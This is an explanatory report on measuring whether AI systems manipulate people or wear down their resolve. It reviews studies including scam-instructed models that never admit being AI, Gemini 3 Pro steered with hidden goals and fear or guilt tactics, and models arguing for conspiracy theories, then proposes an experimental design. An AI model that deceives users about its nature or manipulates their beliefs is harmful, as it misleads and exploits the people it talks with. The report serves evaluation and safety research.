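Disclosure rules will do little against criminals, who can instruct an AI to deny being one. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions for their scam study and asked each one in five different ways whether it was an AI, repeating every question 20 times. None of the models ever disclosed that it was. The researchers also ran 250 artificial romance-scam conversations through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but only for innocent remarks, because most of what a scammer writes while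 building trust is friendly.

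## How could an evaluation measure whether resolve is wearing down?

None of the AI studies described so far started with people who had refused something, pressed them for several weeks and counted how many gave in. AI companies do test whether their models can manipulate people, and a large Google DeepMind study shows how such a test works and what a test of resolve would have to add.

### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

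Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave a position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups:

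- In *explicit steering*, people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- In *non-explicit steering*, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone.
- The control group read cards whose arguments favored one side.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their position again. Depending on the subject, they could then give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, stake extra money on their investment plan, or trade some of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. They believed these choices were real until a debriefing, when the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

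The percentages below come from the study's raw counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
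| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed far more minds than the cards did in finance, and somewhat more in policy. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only with explicit steering. It significantly affected the money choice only in finance. There, committing money wasn't obviously a mistake, because a staked dollar could double, stay the same or fall to 50 cents.

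Because the control group read cards, the study can't separate manipulation from the ordinary benefits of a conversation. Some people may have changed their investments because they could ask questions and understood the funds better. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy.

The results also varied by country, and India usually differed from the other two. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take another step such as signing a petition, though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. An evaluation that measured only beliefs in one country would not have shown this difference.

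### Propensity and efficacy

The study measured *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative methods, separately from *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative method under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet nearly the same share of people changed sides (49% and 46%), and nearly the same share gave money. Explicit steering did make a difference in the health experiments, but the researchers didn't count manipulative replies there. How often a model uses manipulative methods is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it influences people, though the two may be related in some settings.

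People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

Counting manipulative replies is also difficult. The researchers used another language model to judge the replies. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched the human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones.

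Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reached a similar result with 233 people and hypothetical decisions. In emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with someone, 42.3% of choices shifted toward a harmful option when the AI had a hidden objective, and 41.5% when it also had a list of psychological tactics. With a neutral AI the figure was 12.8%. The neutral AI makes this a better comparison than cards, because everyone had a conversation. (In financial scenarios, both manipulative versions produced harmful shifts in about 60% of cases. The paper gives the neutral figure as 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another.)

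A propensity score also depends on the request. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%. A model that refuses the most extreme requests may still comply with milder ones that do harm.

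### What one session leaves out

The DeepMind participants never refused anything. Any petition or campaign group the researchers offered them matched the opinion they had just given. Someone who still disagreed with the model but wanted to please it or end the conversation had no way to show this.

A single short session also can't show whether the tenth request works better than the first, or whether a change lasts. Sabour and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to shift toward harmful options in the later of their three emotional scenarios, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Three scenarios are also too few to learn much about how resolve wears down.

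Measuring beliefs during a conversation gives more detail. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that asks people to rate their belief after every message from an AI persuader. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups based on their ratings. The beliefs of 44 people barely changed, while those of the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

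This sorting method always produces groups, so the groups don't prove there are two kinds of people. But the early jump is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI were gradually wearing people down, and measuring only before and after would have missed the jump's timing. However, most of these conversations had only four turns and a ten-minute limit, and the pattern might be different over eight weeks. Asking for repeated ratings may also change the result, since people may try to stay consistent with what they said a minute ago.

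Having software read the transcripts and estimate how much people had changed would be cheaper, but four existing methods for detecting manipulation gave scores that did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested the methods in March on conversations in which 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Each conversation had five to ten turns, and some of the AI assistants had hidden incentives.

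That comparison used the size of the change and ignored its direction, so a tactic that backfired counted the same as one that worked. Language models did only moderately well when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. The correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people, and an evaluator still needs to ask the participants.

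### Why a simulated user can't get tired

Simulated users are a tempting alternative to following real people for months, which is slow and expensive. In November, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues released PERSIST, a dataset from their paper *MERIT* (2026). Each year from 2015 to 2025, its 60 simulated customers discuss renewing their car insurance. Each customer has a profile (such as skeptical or budget-conscious), a dominant personality trait and an income level. Between some conversations the customer has an accident, a change in income or another event that affects how they negotiate.

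A language model wrote most of the customers' replies, and human annotators wrote some. Reviewers checked that later conversations were consistent with earlier ones. The dataset contains 643 conversations, or nearly 11 per customer.

A long simulated history like this can help researchers study the AI's side of a relationship, such as whether it remembers an earlier refusal or presses harder the following year. But the simulation can't show whether a human customer would wear down, because the model playing the customer doesn't lose sleep, get bored or have other things to do. The ten years between the first and last conversations are only a change of date in the model's instructions.

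If a simulated customer gave in when a request was repeated for the ninth time, the model playing the customer might be imitating stories about tired people, following its instructions or just being agreeable. Researchers could program the customer's resistance to fall after every request, but then the result would only reflect that assumption.

Simulated people differ from real ones even in short conversations. Moore, Goodman and their colleagues had a language model rate how human the participants in persuasion dialogues seemed, out of 100. Real people averaged 80 and ordinary simulated people about 65. A simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. This simulator seemed more human to the model than the ordinary ones did, but that isn't evidence that it would respond to weeks of pressure as a person would.

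Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. In the DeepMind study, the explicitly steered model used manipulative methods in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people. Simulations are therefore best used to find worrying behavior cheaply, before testing its effects on people.

### A proposed experiment

The design proposed below combines methods from the studies above and from interrogation research. It is meant to distinguish between more chances to give in, weaker resistance, honest persuasion and attachment.

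An evaluation could give participants a financial reason to keep refusing. Participants answer factual questions that have checkable answers, and they earn a few dollars for each answer that is right at the end. They then see an alternative answer and refuse it by confirming their own. Over the following weeks, they talk with an AI about various subjects, and once per session it asks them to switch. They lose money if they switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

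Participants whose original answers are wrong should switch if they hear good reasons, while those whose answers are right should hold out. The invented numbers below show why an experiment needs both correct and incorrect demands to switch.

| | Switch when the AI is right | Switch when the AI is wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Later, if people respond better to good evidence | 60% | 10% | 13.5 |
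| Later, if people resist everything less | 60% | 20% | 6 |

If every demand were correct, the two later results would look identical. The odds ratio compares the odds of switching to a right answer with the odds of switching to a wrong one. In the last row, this ratio is the same as in the first session, so people are no worse at telling correct demands from incorrect ones, but they give in more easily to both.

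People can also give in to an incorrect demand because they have been persuaded that it is correct. Costello and colleagues asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A model with its safeguards removed raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. In the proposed experiment, the AI should therefore make only accurate statements, though accurate statements can still mislead if they are chosen selectively.

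At the end, participants also bet privately on each question, on a form the AI can't see, for a separate payment. Someone who switched answers in the conversation but privately bets on their original answer has complied without being convinced. If their private bet has changed too, the AI has convinced them, whether or not the new answer is correct.

Public and private answers can differ in either direction, because people may act on something they don't believe or hold back from acting on a new belief. In the conspiracy study, three newer models raised people's belief by 16 to 23 points on average, but the share willing to post in favor of the theory rose by only about 4 to 9 percentage points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant for any of the three models.

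Researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or eight sessions with the AI. In the four- and eight-session groups, they would pair each person the AI presses to switch with a yoked control, as in the interrogation experiments. The control has the same number of sessions, of the same length and with the same AI, but the AI never asks them to switch.

In the last session, the AI asks everyone to change an answer it has never raised. People who gave in earlier take this test too, so the groups remain comparable. If the people the AI pressed switch more often than their controls, the earlier requests weakened their resistance. If the controls with eight sessions switch more often than people with one, contact alone had an effect, perhaps because they had grown attached to the AI or come to trust it. If neither happens but many people have switched their original answers, repetition may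 simply have given them more chances to give in.

The new request at the end can't detect weakening that is limited to the original answer. To detect that, researchers can track the share of remaining refusers who switch at each session. They can do this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse.

Suppose 600 people are still refusing when the second session starts. During that session, 60 switch (10%) and 40 leave the study. Of the remaining 500, 60 switch at the third session (12%). The rate has risen even though the same number switched both times. The estimated share of the 600 who would still be refusing after both sessions if no one had left is 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%.

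This estimate assumes that the 40 who left would have behaved like those who stayed. Those who left might have been about to give in, or they might have been the most determined refusers. Researchers should repeat the calculation under both assumptions. They should also keep the requests equally polite and long throughout, so that the AI's tactics don't change.

A month after the last session, the researchers, not the AI, ask everyone the same questions again. People who merely complied should mostly return to their original answers, just as people who confess only to comply retract once the pressure ends. The effects of honest persuasion also fade, so the researchers compare how often people return to their original answers after the AI talked them into a correct answer and after it talked them into an incorrect one.

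### How many people would it take?

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who give in. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 10% of the controls and 15% of the people the AI had pressed give in during the final test, n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

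| Share who give in | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% rising to 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% rising to 15% | about 680 |
| 10% rising to 20% | about 200 |

The romance-baiting study had 22 participants, so it could not have detected anything but a very large effect of this kind.

These figures are for people who finish. Only 29% of the people who registered for the four-week Talk2AI study made it into its final dataset. With the same losses, a group of 680 finishers would require about 2,340 registrations, and the five groups in the proposed design would need about 11,700. That is slightly more people than DeepMind tested, and many of them would have to attend eight sessions. A first study could leave out the two four-session groups and register about 7,000.

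Even this estimate is optimistic, because some people won't refuse at the start. Testing whether incorrect demands wear people down more than correct ones would take even more people. A small study that found no wearing down would therefore be very weak evidence that none occurs.

### What ethics rules out

Researchers can't keep participants awake, threaten them or make it hard to leave. They should screen out people whom the pressure might harm, cap the length of sessions and explain the experiment fully at the end. Sabour and colleagues took several such precautions. They excluded people with vulnerable mental or physical health and used only hypothetical decisions. In the proposed experiment, the money has to seem real to participants during the session, but the researchers could pay everyone the full amount afterwards.

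Debriefing can correct false beliefs as well as explain the study. After Costello and colleagues' model promoted a conspiracy theory, a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. People ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points in the first experiment. But an immediate correction would ruin a one-month follow-up, because nobody could tell which beliefs would have lasted without it. The best compromise is probably to use facts so trivial that a month of being wrong about them does no harm.

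The protections also bias the results in different directions. Rested people with little at stake can resist more easily than someone talking to a companion app at three in the morning. People who hate the pressure can leave, and if more of them leave the pressed groups than the control groups, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. But giving up a few dollars is easy, and paid volunteers may agree because they think the researchers want them to. The result is therefore not a reliable minimum estimate of what happens outside the laboratory.

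Recruitment also biases the results. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 72% of people used AI frequently or daily. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Researchers should measure both AI use and trust in AI before an experiment starts, since a heavy user who also trusts the AI could be either harder or easier to persuade.

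### Accuracy instructions

Some safeguards can be tested without a multi-week study. In an experiment with 818 people, Costello and colleagues tested one of the simplest, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this experiment with a separate one in which the same model had permission to lie.

| | Permission to lie | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when promoting a conspiracy theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
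| Fall in belief when arguing against one | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when promoting | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the harmful effect by nearly two thirds without detectably changing the model's ability to correct false beliefs. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as it had been told to. In many of these, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

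When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. *Just the Facts* provides related evidence that factual content matters more than length. Telling an AI to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening its effect on conspiracy beliefs.

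The instruction protects resolve mainly by preventing false evidence. It would have stopped a police chatbot from inventing a failed polygraph. But it doesn't limit how often an AI repeats a request or how much someone fears losing the AI's company, and whoever controls the AI's instructions can leave this one out. A rule against repeating a request after a clear refusal would address repetition directly, and the proposed experiment could test it by adding one more group.

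### Company frameworks and the EU code

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and doing so could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

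If a model reached the level, Google would need a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) and approval from an internal review before releasing it to the public. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model, though not as strong as for a model that could automate AI research.

The wording could cover weeks of conversation, but the DeepMind experiments measured one session. The level is also meant for misuse that causes large-scale harm, so an AI that wore down one lonely user would not reach it. A companion app that wore down a million users might be hard to recognize if each user's resolve weakened only a little.

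The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyberattacks. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again.

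The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin demanding information, access to models or recalls. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also bans some manipulative practices but, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment can't inflict that much harm, so researchers have to measure small losses and argue about what they imply for larger ones.

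Companies and regulators are still working out which situations to assess. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the code's signatories discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios. In one useful scenario, a user who has already said no to an AI would talk to it again the next day.
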